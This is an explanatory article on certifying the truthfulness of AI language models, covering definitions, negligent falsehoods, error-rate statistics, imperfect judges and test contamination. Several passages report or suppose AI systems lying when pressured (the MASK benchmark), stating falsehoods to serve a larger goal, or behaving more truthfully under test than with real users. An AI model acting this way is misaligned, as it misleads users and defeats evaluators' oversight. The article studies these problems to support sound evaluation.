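# Certifying the truthfulness of AI models: measuring, bounding and tracking falsehoods in narrow domains

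## What certifying an AI system's truthfulness would mean

Truthfulness certification is a proposed practice in which an evaluator tests an AI system, usually before release, and attests that it meets a stated standard for avoiding falsehoods. These systems are mostly language models, programs that generate text and that companies now use to answer questions about law, medicine, products and many other subjects. Language models sometimes present false or unsupported statements as fact, which is called hallucination. These errors are fluently written, and a user who doesn't already know the answer has no easy way to spot them.

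*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) records a fall in hallucinations by the most advanced models, alongside cases in which systems gave clearly false information because it served some larger goal. Someone deciding whether to let a chatbot advise tenants about eviction still needs a number for how often it gives false information, and some idea of who checked that number and how. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), part of a US government report, names independent certification as one way for companies to back up claims about their systems.

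The idea of certifying truthfulness in particular goes back to a long proposal from the GPT-3 era. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) set out standards for what AI systems may assert and sketched institutions to enforce them. The model available at the time told people that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, so the paper's picture of what AI can do is badly out of date. Its vocabulary and several of the problems it raises have dated less.

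### Truthfulness and honesty

A system is truthful if what it says matches the world and honest if what it says matches what it believes, a distinction that everyday speech blurs. In a separate call for research proposals, Evans gives the example of a system that internally represents the Earth as flat. If it tells a user that the Earth is flat, it is honest but wrong. It would be truthful but dishonest if it said that the Earth is round because that answer scores better on science quizzes.

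Evans and colleagues write the definitions as implications, for every statement S:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then the system believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, because it says only what it believes and believes only what is true. Honesty alone does not guarantee truthfulness. A system that never says anything also counts as perfectly truthful under these definitions, so any error rate needs to be reported with the answer rate, the share of questions that the system answers instead of abstaining.

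The main reason to choose truthfulness as the standard is that an outsider can check it. An evaluator can consult the law to find out whether a statement about eviction law is true, but finding out whether the system believed the statement requires a theory of what belief is in a language model and a way to measure it. A developer who wanted a system free to lie could build one so opaque that the question of what it believed has no answer. Evans and colleagues also worry about systems made of many parts. A company spokesperson can sincerely repeat something that her colleagues know to be false, and a system with many AI components could similarly produce falsehoods without any component contradicting its own beliefs.

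Their other argument concerns incentives. If training rewards a system for a convenient falsehood and punishes dishonesty, the system may tell the truth and forgo the reward, or it may come to believe the falsehood, which they call "strategic delusion". A developer could even cause this deliberately by installing the false belief wherever it misleads customers most. A truthfulness standard closes this loophole because it doesn't excuse sincere errors. Evans and colleagues still wanted certifiers to test for honesty as a supplement where they could, because a system whose statements match its beliefs is less likely to reserve its rare falsehoods for the moments when they do most harm.

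Since then, it has become somewhat easier to measure what a model believes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, asked 30 models neutral questions to establish what each believed, then put the same models in situations that gave them a reason to say otherwise, and counted the contradictions. None of the models they charted was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate and, if anything, less honest. The scenarios were built to elicit lies, so the figures don't measure how often models lie in everyday use. The method also works only if consistent answers to neutral questions count as beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that even a detector of plain falsehoods depends on what the model believes if it is meant to catch the ones the model knows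 are false. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" wherever researchers have no insight into a model's beliefs. The 2021 choice of truthfulness still looks right for a certificate, provided nobody takes the certificate to cover honesty as well.

### Negligent falsehoods

A rule against all false statements would be impossible to apply fairly, because neither evaluators nor AI systems can always identify falsehoods. Evans and colleagues therefore propose penalising only negligent falsehoods, which meet two conditions. First, the statement is unacceptably likely to be false, given everything now known, with the threshold depending on context. A claim that is more likely true than not can still meet this condition if the system made it with far more confidence than was warranted. Second, AI systems of the day should have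 been able to recognise the problem.

In the paper's example, an AI system that sells hats tells a customer that they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only UVB, one part of the ultraviolet range. To decide whether this was negligent, evaluators put other sales systems in as similar a situation as they can and ask about the same hats. The claim was negligent if almost all of them give markedly more truthful answers, and "I don't know" counts as one. The comparison ignores how capable the hat-selling system is, because otherwise a company could excuse its falsehoods by deploying a model that was weak or merely seemed weak.

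Comparing a system's claims with its competitors' fails when every system in the trade has the same reason to exaggerate. If they all overstate the merits of their hats, no claim looks negligent, even though the standard is meant for such trades. The comparison also fails in a niche with only one supplier. As a fallback, Evans and colleagues suggest that evaluators score statements for accuracy between 0 and 1 and train a varied group of AI systems to approximate those scores. A statement would count as negligent if the evaluators and this benchmark group both scored it below a set threshold. This method doesn't need honest competitors, but scoring statements consistently is hard.

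Either way, the standard rises as the comparison systems improve. A sentence that was excusable one year becomes negligent the next, so an undated certificate against this standard would mean very little. Hilton took up the idea of negligent falsehoods as a research goal at OpenAI in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*. He concedes that they are more ambiguous than falsehoods in general, and settles for targeting the plausibly negligent ones. A tester who counts every falsehood avoids that judgement but blames a system for some errors that no system could have avoided.

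### Certification and adjudication

Evaluators can apply a standard before a system goes out into the world or after. Certification means assessing the whole system against the standard, usually before release. Adjudication means judging individual statements once the system has made them, typically because somebody has challenged one. Evans and colleagues list what each would require:

| | Certification | Adjudication |
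|---|---|---|
| Information | Full access to the system before release | Records of statements and their context |
| Technique | A way to assess how truthful a whole system is | A way to judge large numbers of statements for negligence |
| Surroundings | Different treatment for certified and uncertified systems | Many statements open to challenge, and penalties for violations |
| Institution | Assurance that the released system is the certified one | Means of gathering local evidence on disputed statements |
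| Danger | Certifiers block new designs they can't assess, or demand "brainwashed" systems | Adjudicators stifle original ideas, or censor particular claims |

A system may behave differently in certification tests than in real conversations. Hired testers may not behave like customers, and if the testers are automated, a system might be truthful with them and lie to people. A developer could also deliberately design a system to be more truthful during tests, as Volkswagen designed cars to emit less during theirs. Even an honest certificate covers only one particular piece of software, and a user chatting over the internet can't see which software is replying. Evans and colleagues knew of no general technical fix that didn't require trusting some part of the remote machine. They suggested occasional audits instead, with loss of certification for any company that swaps the system.

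Adjudicators judge statements made in actual use, but only after the fact, and only those that reach them. A customer who believed the claim about the hats has no reason to complain. Evans and colleagues therefore see a case for combining the two mechanisms. They suggest that evaluators might search a new system's first few hundred conversations for falsehoods, with the users' consent, whether or not anyone has objected. Political interests could capture either mechanism. One reply to this concern in the online discussion of *Truthful AI* was to make standards optional and let people choose among competing evaluators.

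### The average and the worst case

To certify a whole system, an evaluator has to reduce many statements to a reportable result. Evans and colleagues propose measuring how often the system states negligent falsehoods on average and how bad its falsehoods get in the worst case.

The average could be falsehoods per claim, per word, per question or per conversation, and the choice matters a good deal. If one claim in a thousand is false, a system whose answers each contain 20 claims will put a falsehood into roughly one answer in 50. A developer can also improve a per-claim rate by having the system add a lot of obvious truths.

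Differences in severity also complicate certification. If evaluators just add up shortfalls in accuracy, ten statements that each score 0.9 count as much as one outright lie that scores 0. Evans and colleagues suggest raising each shortfall to a power, (1 − accuracy)^a, so that larger values of a give severe falsehoods more relative weight. With a = 2, the ten statements together count for 0.1, while the lie still counts for 1.

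If a system states a negligent falsehood on one input in a thousand, evaluators need at least thousands of inputs to estimate the rate, more than people can comfortably check by hand. Those inputs must also resemble what real users will type.

To test the worst case, evaluators don't sample inputs but search for those that produce the most severe falsehoods, perhaps with help from other AI systems. Evans and colleagues thought that requiring perfection on this test could be infeasible. Deep learning systems, which learn from large amounts of data and underlie all current language models, tend to behave erratically on some inputs. These failures differ between systems, so almost every other system would correctly handle an input that makes one system fail, and the comparison test would count the falsehood as negligent. Every system might therefore fail a strict worst-case rule.

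They looked for a weaker standard that might still hold everywhere, and suggested that a system should never lie to cover up an earlier mistake. Evaluators would follow each falsehood with further questions and contrary evidence, and require the system to retract the claim. Hilton put tentative numbers on both measures. In ordinary use, 99.9% of a system's unhedged claims should not be negligent falsehoods, and 90% of AI researchers with no special knowledge of the system should fail to extract a negligent falsehood within ten exchanges. The second target is much weaker than a worst-case guarantee because it allows one researcher in ten to succeed.

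### Starting with a narrow domain

Evans and colleagues wanted early experiments in which systems had to meet a standard "within a tightly defined domain". They argued that rules for AI speech would involve many parties with competing interests, some of them moving faster than any regulator, and that a design based on theory alone would probably miss something important. A small trial lets people find out whether the evaluators are reliable and whether anyone wants the standard.

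For a certifier, the paper's technical reasons for narrowing the domain are more persuasive. A model trained to be truthful on scholarly questions about politics may stop being truthful in a discussion of number theory or an argument on Twitter. Worst-case truthfulness is easier to achieve in a system that answers questions only on specific topics. Realistic testing is also easier, because testers can plausibly imitate the people who contact customer service, but not everyone who might talk to a general assistant. However, a system that stays within its limits is less useful because it declines many questions.

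Researchers disagree about whether a collection of narrow certificates would ever add up to trustworthy AI. *Truthfulness standards and credibility*, for example, objects that standards can measure only what evaluators find credible, and may push manipulation into forms that contain no false statement. Others still advocate starting with narrow domains. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes a benchmark, beginning with a few domains, that would extract every claim a careful reader could attribute to a model and check each one against sources.

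### From a measurement to a guarantee

Suppose a railway company's chatbot answers passengers' questions about refunds. A tester asks it 1,000 questions and finds that 12 of the answers are false. The measured error rate is 1.2%, but strictly it applies only to those 1,000 answers, and a passenger's own question probably wasn't among those tested.

To generalize from these 1,000 questions to others, the tester has to consider how they were chosen. Passengers ask some questions constantly, such as how long a refund takes, and others once a year. The distribution of questions is what passengers ask and how often they ask it. If the tester draws the 1,000 questions at random from that distribution, they are a sample, like the voters a pollster calls. Another random sample of 1,000 might have produced 8 false answers, or 17.

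Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard way to allow for this luck. For right-or-wrong scores, the typical sampling error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n the number of questions, which here is about 0.34 percentage points. Going 1.96 times that distance either side of the observed 1.2% gives a 95% confidence range of roughly 0.5% to 1.9%. The confidence level describes the method. If many testers each drew their own 1,000 questions and did the same calculation, about 95 in 100 of their ranges would contain the chatbot's true error rate, but no tester could tell from the result alone whether theirs did. The top of the range, 1.9%, is the bound, and a cautious buyer should give it more weight than the observed rate.

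The US standards agency NIST now makes the same distinction. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) offers a statistical model for such evaluations, and NIST's summary, *New Report*, distinguishes accuracy on a test's own questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The uncertainty is larger for the wider population, so two models can differ clearly on the test but show no clear difference beyond it. These methods don't help if the AI model was trained on the test questions. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models on data their developers can't see (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*).

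The 1.9% bound applies only to questions drawn the way the tester drew them and put to the same chatbot under the same refund rules. Suppose the test took place in spring, and by autumn the railway has rewritten its rules, a strike has brought in thousands of passengers with new questions, and the supplier has installed a newer model. Statisticians call such a change in the questions or conditions distribution shift. The error rate may still be below 1.9%, but the calculation no longer supports that conclusion. Even a test with 100,000 questions in spring would only have measured the spring error rate more precisely, without showing how well the chatbot would answer questions about the strike.

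## Stating the claim and building the test

Suppose the railway company now wants to advertise its refund chatbot as "98% accurate". That claim is too vague to test. The 98% could refer to questions, answers or single statements, and it's unclear whether "please contact our office" counts as an accurate answer. The company has to settle these points in writing before the test, because a tester who settles them after seeing the results can choose definitions that let almost any chatbot pass.

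Official guidance helps only a little. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments until March 2026 on a draft guide to testing language models with benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The draft recommends defining clear objectives and then choosing benchmarks that meet them. Commenters from Princeton University replied that accuracy alone is not a sufficient objective. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, doesn't cover how to build an evaluation or interpret the results.

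A claim that somebody could test might run like this: *Version 4.2 of the chatbot, using the refund conditions of 1 October 2026, gives a materially false answer to fewer than 2% of the questions that passengers type in English about refunds on domestic tickets, and answers at least 85% of those questions, with 95% confidence.*

| What the claim must fix | The railway's choice | What can happen otherwise |
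|---|---|---|
| Domain | English questions about refunds on domestic tickets | The company tests easy questions and passengers ask hard ones |
| System | Version 4.2, with its instructions, documents and settings | The supplier swaps in another model |
| Unit | One answer | Readers take a rate per statement for a rate per answer |
| Severity | "Material" means that the error could cost a passenger money or a right | A misspelt station counts as much as a wrong deadline |
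| Omissions | Leaving out a condition that changes the outcome makes an answer false | "You can claim a refund" passes although the deadline was yesterday |
| Abstentions | Not errors, but at most 15% of questions | A chatbot that never answers passes |
| Threshold and confidence | Under 2%, at 95% confidence | A bad chatbot passes on a lucky sample |

"System" includes the model's settings as well as the model itself. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, lists the same model several times at different levels of reasoning effort. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* also fixes the maximum length of an answer and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. The format of the documents also matters. Artificial Analysis and the data company Surge AI run the same 100 document-reading tasks, but they feed in the documents differently and use different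 judges, and Artificial Analysis warns that the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

Severity needs a definition that two people would apply in the same way. In one of Artificial Analysis's legal benchmarks, a piece of work that meets every other criterion still scores zero if it contains a "material" hallucination. This rule is strict about serious errors and lenient about small ones, which is probably what a law firm wants. But the score then depends on which hallucinations the judges consider material. The railway could instead set two thresholds, say 2% for errors that cost money and 5% for all errors.

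Benchmarks differ a lot in how they score omissions and abstentions. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asks a model for a short overview of a person or thing that includes three particular facts. Each correct fact earns a point, and a fact the model leaves out counts as wrong. A model that admits it doesn't recognise the subject gets one point, the same score as a model with one fact right and two wrong. That may be a sensible way to discourage guessing, but a passenger who acts on the two wrong facts would be worse off than one who is told that the model doesn't know.

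### True, or supported by the document

A tester can check a chatbot's answer against the world or against a document the company gave the chatbot, and the results can differ. Suppose the document is a help page that lists last year's £5 administration fee, and the fee is now £10. A chatbot that answers £5 is faithful to the document but wrong. If it answers £10, perhaps because it saw the new fee in training, it is right, but the document doesn't support its answer.

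Hallucination figures mix these two standards. The legal benchmark with the zero-score rule checks work against the documents supplied with the task. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) instead checks answers against facts from authoritative publications and gives the model no documents. Artificial Analysis uses a weaker standard for one benchmark of office work. It instructs the judge, which sees only the finished work, to check that citations are present, specific and well formed, and not to fail the work because the judge can't open the source. A well-formed citation to a page that contradicts the sentence would pass. That standard is tolerable for grading a market-research memo but would be useless for a truthfulness certificate.

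A narrow domain makes this problem smaller. The railway's conditions of carriage create the passenger's right to a refund, so an answer that correctly follows from the conditions is also true. The help page only summarises them. The claim should therefore name the conditions, with their date, as the authority. But in medicine, a treatment guideline can be out of date or mistaken, so a chatbot that follows it perfectly can still tell a patient something false.

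### What the percentage is a share of

AA-Omniscience shows how much the choice of denominator can change a figure. The current version, described in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), dates from October 2026 and has 3,000 short-answer questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. A grading model sorts the answers into four classes, which Jackson and colleagues illustrate with a question asking for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8, so "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A statement of uncertainty about the value counts as not attempted.

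Write c, p, i and a for the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted answers. The three main measures are then:

- Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- Net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)
- Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, among those it fails to answer correctly. For the rest of those questions, it gives a partial answer or admits that it doesn't know.

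Google's Gemini 4 Carbon currently has the highest net score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%. If we ignore partial answers and let c and i now stand for the correct and incorrect shares of all questions, the net score gives c − i = 0.54 and the hallucination rate gives i = 0.11 × (1 − c). Combining these gives 1.11c = 0.65, so c is about 0.59 and i about 0.046. The model answers 59% of the questions correctly, gets 4.6% wrong and abstains on the other 37%. About 7% of the answers it gives are therefore wrong. The hallucination rate is higher because it is a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly, including those on which it abstained.

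Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. The same arithmetic gives a very different profile:

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, as a share of all questions | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 4.6% | 22% |
| Wrong, as a share of attempted questions | 7% | 24% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 11% | 69% |
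| Abstentions, as a share of all questions | 37% | 10% |

Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than the other model, but it also gives nearly five times as many wrong answers. Their net scores are only eight points apart because each wrong answer cancels just one correct answer. If each wrong answer subtracted three points, Claude Fable 5.1 would score about 2 and the other model about 45. The right penalty depends on what a wrong answer does to the person who gets it, so no calculation can settle it. Someone preparing for a pub quiz may well prefer the model with more correct answers.

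A model can also have a very low hallucination rate while answering only a modest share of questions correctly. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, but isn't among the top three on net score, so it can't have answered more than about half of the questions correctly. A model that abstained on every question would have a net score of zero, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025.

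These figures are easy to misreport. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by total answers. It then reports 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for one model, which would add up to 142% of its answers. The 88% actually applies to the 46% of questions that the model didn't answer correctly, so it gave wrong answers to about 40% of all the questions.

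Longer answers again require a choice between measuring errors per claim and per answer. Suppose a passenger asks about a cancelled train and the chatbot replies with four claims, one of them false. The error rate per claim is 25%. If the chatbot adds 16 claims that nobody doubts, such as that tickets cost money, the rate falls to 5%, but the passenger is just as misled.

A tester can block this trick by counting only the claims that bear on the question, or by counting the answers that contain a false claim. But a rate per answer makes thorough systems look bad, since every extra claim is another chance to be wrong. The fairest report gives the rate per answer, the rate per claim and the average number of claims in an answer. If there is room for only one figure, the rate per answer is the better choice because it is closer to what a passenger experiences.

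### Drawing the questions

Jackson and colleagues built their questions with an automated agent, which drew facts from authoritative publications, turned them into questions and removed those that were ambiguous or too easy. They wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and they tried each one on models from many laboratories to make sure the final set was hard. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis removed questions that nearly every model had learned to answer, and most models' scores fell although the models hadn't changed.

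This method is useful for comparing models but poorly suited to estimating how often one of them misleads its users. The 4.6% above is a share of questions selected for difficulty, so Gemini 4 Carbon could be wrong far less often on what people usually ask, or more often in some niche that the benchmark doesn't cover. Performance also varied by subject in the 2025 results, with models from three laboratories leading in the six broad domains.

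For a certificate, the tester needs questions from real use. If the railway's chatbot is already running, its logs are the obvious source. The tester draws conversations at random from a recent period, removes personal details and leaves the rest unedited, including typing errors and half-finished sentences. Questions that rest on a mistake, such as "how do I use my 60-day refund right?" when the limit is 28 days, also need to stay in, because tidying up the questions would make the test easier than real use.

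Before launch there are no logs. The nearest substitute is usually a set of questions passengers have already asked the company's human staff by email or chat, or a trial with a few hundred volunteers. Neither exactly matches real use. People may write more curtly to a machine than to a person, and may ask it things they'd be embarrassed to ask a clerk. If the company bases its claim on either source, it should say so and repeat the test once real conversations exist.

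A random sample will include few rare questions, even if they are serious. Suppose 5% of questions concern compensation after a missed connection, where mistakes are expensive. A random sample of 1,000 would contain only about 50 of them. The tester can instead draw 500 questions from this group and 500 from the rest, then weight each group's error rate by its real share of questions. If the chatbot is wrong on 6% of compensation questions and 1% of the others, its overall error rate is 0.05 × 6% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.25%. Pooling the 1,000 answers without weighting would give 3.5%. The company should also publish the 6%, because that rate matters most to passengers who have missed a connection.

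### Reference answers and long answers

It is safer for experts to write the right answers before they see the chatbot's, since a fluent wrong answer can persuade even an expert. They should include the clause that supports each answer. At least two experts should do this independently, because they will sometimes disagree.

Suppose two ticketing specialists agree on 970 of 1,000 questions, and the chatbot gets 8 of those wrong. On the other 30, each of the chatbot's answers matches one specialist and contradicts the other. If the tester accepts either specialist's view, the error rate is 0.8%. If both specialists must agree with the chatbot, it is 3.8%. Whether the chatbot meets the railway's claim of under 2% therefore depends on how the tester scores the 30 disputed questions.

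It's better to keep the 30 disputed questions and accept an answer only if it tells the passenger that the point is unclear. Passengers will go on asking these questions, and dropping them from the test would remove them from the certified domain without telling anyone. Where the rule is too strict, the tester can publish both figures. Jackson and colleagues did something similar to dropping the questions, which is reasonable for a benchmark of knowledge. They rewrote "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020, and deleted questions that they couldn't repair.

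A long answer has to be split into claims that a judge can mark as true or false. One established method, FActScore, splits a text into small factual claims and reports the share that the evidence supports. But "Refunds take 14 days, or 28 if you paid by cheque" could be one claim or two, and "You have to send it by post" can't be judged without the sentence before it. A single mistake, such as treating a ticket as refundable, can also produce five false claims about how to get the money. Two testers with different splitting rules can report different error rates for identical answers, so the rules should be stated with any claim about the model's truthfulness. Splitting also can't detect what an answer leaves out, so the tester needs a list of the conditions each answer must mention, which the experts can write along with the reference answers.

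### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Checking 10,000 answers by hand is slow and expensive, so most testers use another language model as the judge. They usually report its verdicts as facts, but the judge makes mistakes that don't cancel out.

Two numbers describe such a judge: its sensitivity, the share of false answers it flags, and its specificity, the share of true answers it doesn't flag. A bad judge can still agree with humans most of the time. The two automated checks in KGHaluBench agree with human reviewers 79% and 88% of the time, but if only 3% of the answers were false, a judge that approved every answer would agree with humans 97% of the time.

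Judges can be much better at recognising valid text than at catching invalid text. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from the National University of Singapore, tested 14 language models on whether pieces of feedback were valid. The models recognised valid feedback more than 96% of the time but caught less than 25% of the invalid or hallucinated feedback. Feedback isn't the same as factual claims, and a better judge may do better. But in a truthfulness test, a judge with a sensitivity of 25% and a specificity of 96% would flag 4% of the answers from a perfect chatbot and only about 8% from a chatbot that was wrong a fifth of the time.

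If the tester knows the sensitivity and specificity, the error can be undone. Let r be the true error rate. The judge flags a share of the false answers, r × sensitivity, and also some true ones, (1 − r) × (1 − specificity). Added together:

flagged share = r × sensitivity + (1 − r) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for r gives:

r = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

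Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, and flags 5% of the chatbot's answers. Then r = (0.05 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.88, or about 3.4%. In a test of 10,000 answers, roughly 341 are false, and the judge flags 307 of them. It also flags 193 of the 9,659 true answers, for a total of 500.

The formula comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied it to language models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They count correct answers where this example counts false ones, so sensitivity and specificity are swapped in their version. They also showed when the uncorrected figure is too high and when it is too low. With the judge in the example, the flagged share is too high when the true error rate is below about 17% and too low when it is above that. Uncorrected figures therefore tend to make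 good systems look worse than they are and bad systems look better.

The tester doesn't know the judge's sensitivity and specificity exactly and has to estimate them by having people check some of the answers the judge has marked. This adds uncertainty that more machine-judged answers can't remove. In one example from Lee and colleagues, with a rather weak judge, it took about 200 human-checked answers to narrow the range for the true accuracy to under 10 percentage points, even with unlimited machine-judged ones. That range is much too wide for a claim about 2%. Lee and colleagues also suggest getting more from the same human effort by checking a small batch first, then concentrating on whichever kind of answer contributes more to the uncertainty.

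The correction still works when the share of false answers changes. A tester can estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity on a batch with unusually many errors, then use those estimates for a chatbot that makes few. But the judge must be as accurate on the new chatbot's true answers, and on its false ones, as it was on the batch. If the new chatbot's mistakes are subtler, the judge's sensitivity will be lower than estimated and the corrected error rate will be too low.

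### When errors are rare

This gets harder as systems improve. Suppose the chatbot's true error rate is 0.1% and the judge still has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity. Of 10,000 answers, 10 are false and the judge flags 9 of them. It also flags 2% of the 9,990 true answers, or about 200, so about 96% of its flags are false alarms.

The formula still works in theory, but the tester now has to estimate 9 real errors among about 209 flags by subtracting the expected number of false alarms. A small error in the judge's assumed specificity can therefore make the estimate badly wrong. If the specificity is really 97.9%, a tester who assumes 98% gets an error rate of 0.21%, more than double the true rate. If it is really 98.2%, the same assumption gives a negative error rate. Measuring the specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 75,000 human-checked true answers, far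 more than the 10,000 answers the judge was meant to spare people from checking.

It makes sense to have people read the 209 flagged answers next. This removes the false alarms with a fiftieth of the work of checking every answer. It doesn't catch the false answers that the judge missed, so people also need to check a random sample of the unflagged answers.

The tester should name the chosen judge in the claim. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash after comparing it and three other models with human graders, and version 1.1 uses GPT-5.6 Luna instead. When Artificial Analysis (2026) updated the graders behind its overall index in August, most models' scores moved by less than a point, but one moved by 2.7. A change of that size hardly matters in a ranking, but it could change a certificate with a 2% limit from pass to fail.

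### A test that allows for the judge

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure for deciding whether to issue a certificate, which is a separate problem from correcting an estimate. The tester starts by assuming that the system is unacceptable, with a true error rate at or above the limit, and certifies it only if the results would be very unlikely under that assumption. The procedure is meant to give an unacceptable system at most a 5% chance of being certified.

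The procedure uses two sets of answers. People label a small calibration set, and the judge labels both this set and a much larger one. From the small set the tester estimates the judge's sensitivity and its false alarm rate, which is 1 minus the specificity. The next step is to turn the limit on true errors into a limit on flags:

limit on flags = false alarm rate + (sensitivity − false alarm rate) × limit on errors

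For a 5% limit on errors and the judge from the earlier example, this is 0.02 + 0.88 × 0.05 = 6.4%. The tester then lowers the 6.4% by a safety margin of 1.645 standard errors for a 5% risk. The standard error includes both the random variation from sampling the large set and the uncertainty about the judge.

For example, a machine judge might flag 5% of a chatbot's 10,000 answers. If people have labelled another 1,000 answers and found 34 false, the safety margin lowers the limit from 6.4% to about 5.5%, and the chatbot passes. If they have labelled only 200 and found 7 false, the limit falls to about 4.5% and the same chatbot fails, because seven false answers are too few to establish how good the judge is at catching them.

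Feng and colleagues also worked out when a judge is worth using. Sometimes a tester gets a more powerful test by ignoring the 10,000 machine verdicts and using only the human labels. Their condition compares the gap between sensitivity and false alarm rate with the uncertainty about both. At a 5% limit and a true error rate of 3.4%, the judge in the example barely satisfies the condition, so the 10,000 extra verdicts add almost nothing. At a 2% limit and a true rate of 1%, it fails by a wide margin, and the human labels alone give a more powerful test. The limits of interest for truthfulness certificates are low, so a judge would need a false alarm rate much lower than 2% to be worth using.

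In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe replies, the procedure kept wrongful certification at about the intended 5%. The models were fairly small, and the main simulation used a failure limit of 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 machine ones, so the results don't show that the procedure works equally well for factual errors at 1%. The mathematical guarantee is also approximate, because the theorem adds a term to the 5% that shrinks only as the samples grow, although Feng and colleagues describe the guarantee as holding for any finite sample. They acknowledge that the approximation may become unreliable when failures are rare or the calibration set is tiny, and that human disagreement about the labels remains an unsolved problem. They also warn testers not to pick a judge using the same labels that later calibrate it.

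Prediction-powered inference, a competing method, also combines a few human labels with many machine verdicts, but it doesn't model the judge's two kinds of error separately. Prediction-powered inference was usually the more powerful test in the experiments. The argument for Feng and colleagues' procedure is that it shows the tester what is wrong with the judge, which makes it easier to find a better one.

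### Keeping the test out of the training data

All of this fails if the chatbot has seen the questions before. When test questions and their answers end up in a model's training data, researchers call this contamination. The model can then recall those answers without being able to answer similar questions. This can happen without anyone cheating, because developers train on enormous amounts of internet text, which includes published benchmarks.

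The usual defence is to keep the questions secret, but then outsiders can't check them for mistakes. Artificial Analysis compromises by publishing some of its questions and holding back the rest. For version 1.1, it dropped the 600 questions it had published with the original benchmark and released a new public set. It then compared 86 models' results on the public and private questions. The correlation was 0.991, and the average net score was 0.2 points lower on the public questions.

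Artificial Analysis took those figures at the launch in October 2026, when the questions had only just come out and no model could have trained on them. The comparison therefore shows that the two sets are equally hard, not that contamination isn't a problem. It is a useful baseline, since a model that later does much better on the public questions has probably seen them. Each model's own pair of scores would show this more clearly than the average, which would move by only about 0.1 if one model in 86 gained 10 points on the public questions by memorising them.

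A secret test also becomes less secret with use. Testing a model on the developer's own servers shows the developer the questions, though not the reference answers. Scores leak information as well. Suppose a company submits 20 versions of its chatbot to the same secret test of 1,000 questions, and each has a true error rate of 2%. The luckiest version will probably have a measured error rate of around 1.2%, and the company can apply for a certificate with that one. A certifier can prevent this by limiting attempts or drawing new questions for each one.

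NIST launched its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) programme in July 2026 to provide secret tests as a public service. Under the plan in NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), outside organisations contribute a task and data they have never published, and developers volunteer their models. NIST runs the tests itself and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. It hopes to offer hundreds of tests eventually.

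The programme began with three tests, which NIST's *AITE Overview* describes as image tasks. One uses measurements from quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices that can hold single electrons), another uses pictures of human genome data, and the third uses scenes that may show a public emergency. The tests have 641, 10,000 and 3,000 trials, and at the launch NIST had results for a single example model. NIST plans to add language tasks later. Its *FAQs* warn readers not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks, and add that a result isn't an endorsement of any product. The railway couldn't get its chatbot's truthfulness tested there yet, but it could offer NIST its refund questions as data for a new test.

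## From a test score to a bound on the error rate

The approximation behind the railway chatbot's 1.9% bound fails when the tester finds no false answers. The observed error rate is then 0, the sampling error √(p(1 − p)/n) is also 0, and the calculation gives a true error rate of exactly zero, whether the tester checked five answers or 5,000. A good system may well make no mistakes on a small test, so certifiers need a method that still works in that case.

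### A test with no errors

Let p be the chatbot's true error rate, and assume that its answers are independent, meaning that one false answer doesn't change the chance of another. Each answer is true with probability 1 − p, so all n answers are true with probability (1 − p)^n. A chatbot that is wrong 10% of the time has about a 12% chance of getting 20 answers in a row right, and one that is wrong 20% of the time has about a 1% chance.

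The tester can therefore rule out any error rate that would produce an error-free test less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left is the upper bound:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When p is small, the bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − p is about −p. For 75 error-free answers, the exact formula gives 3.9% and the approximation gives 4%.

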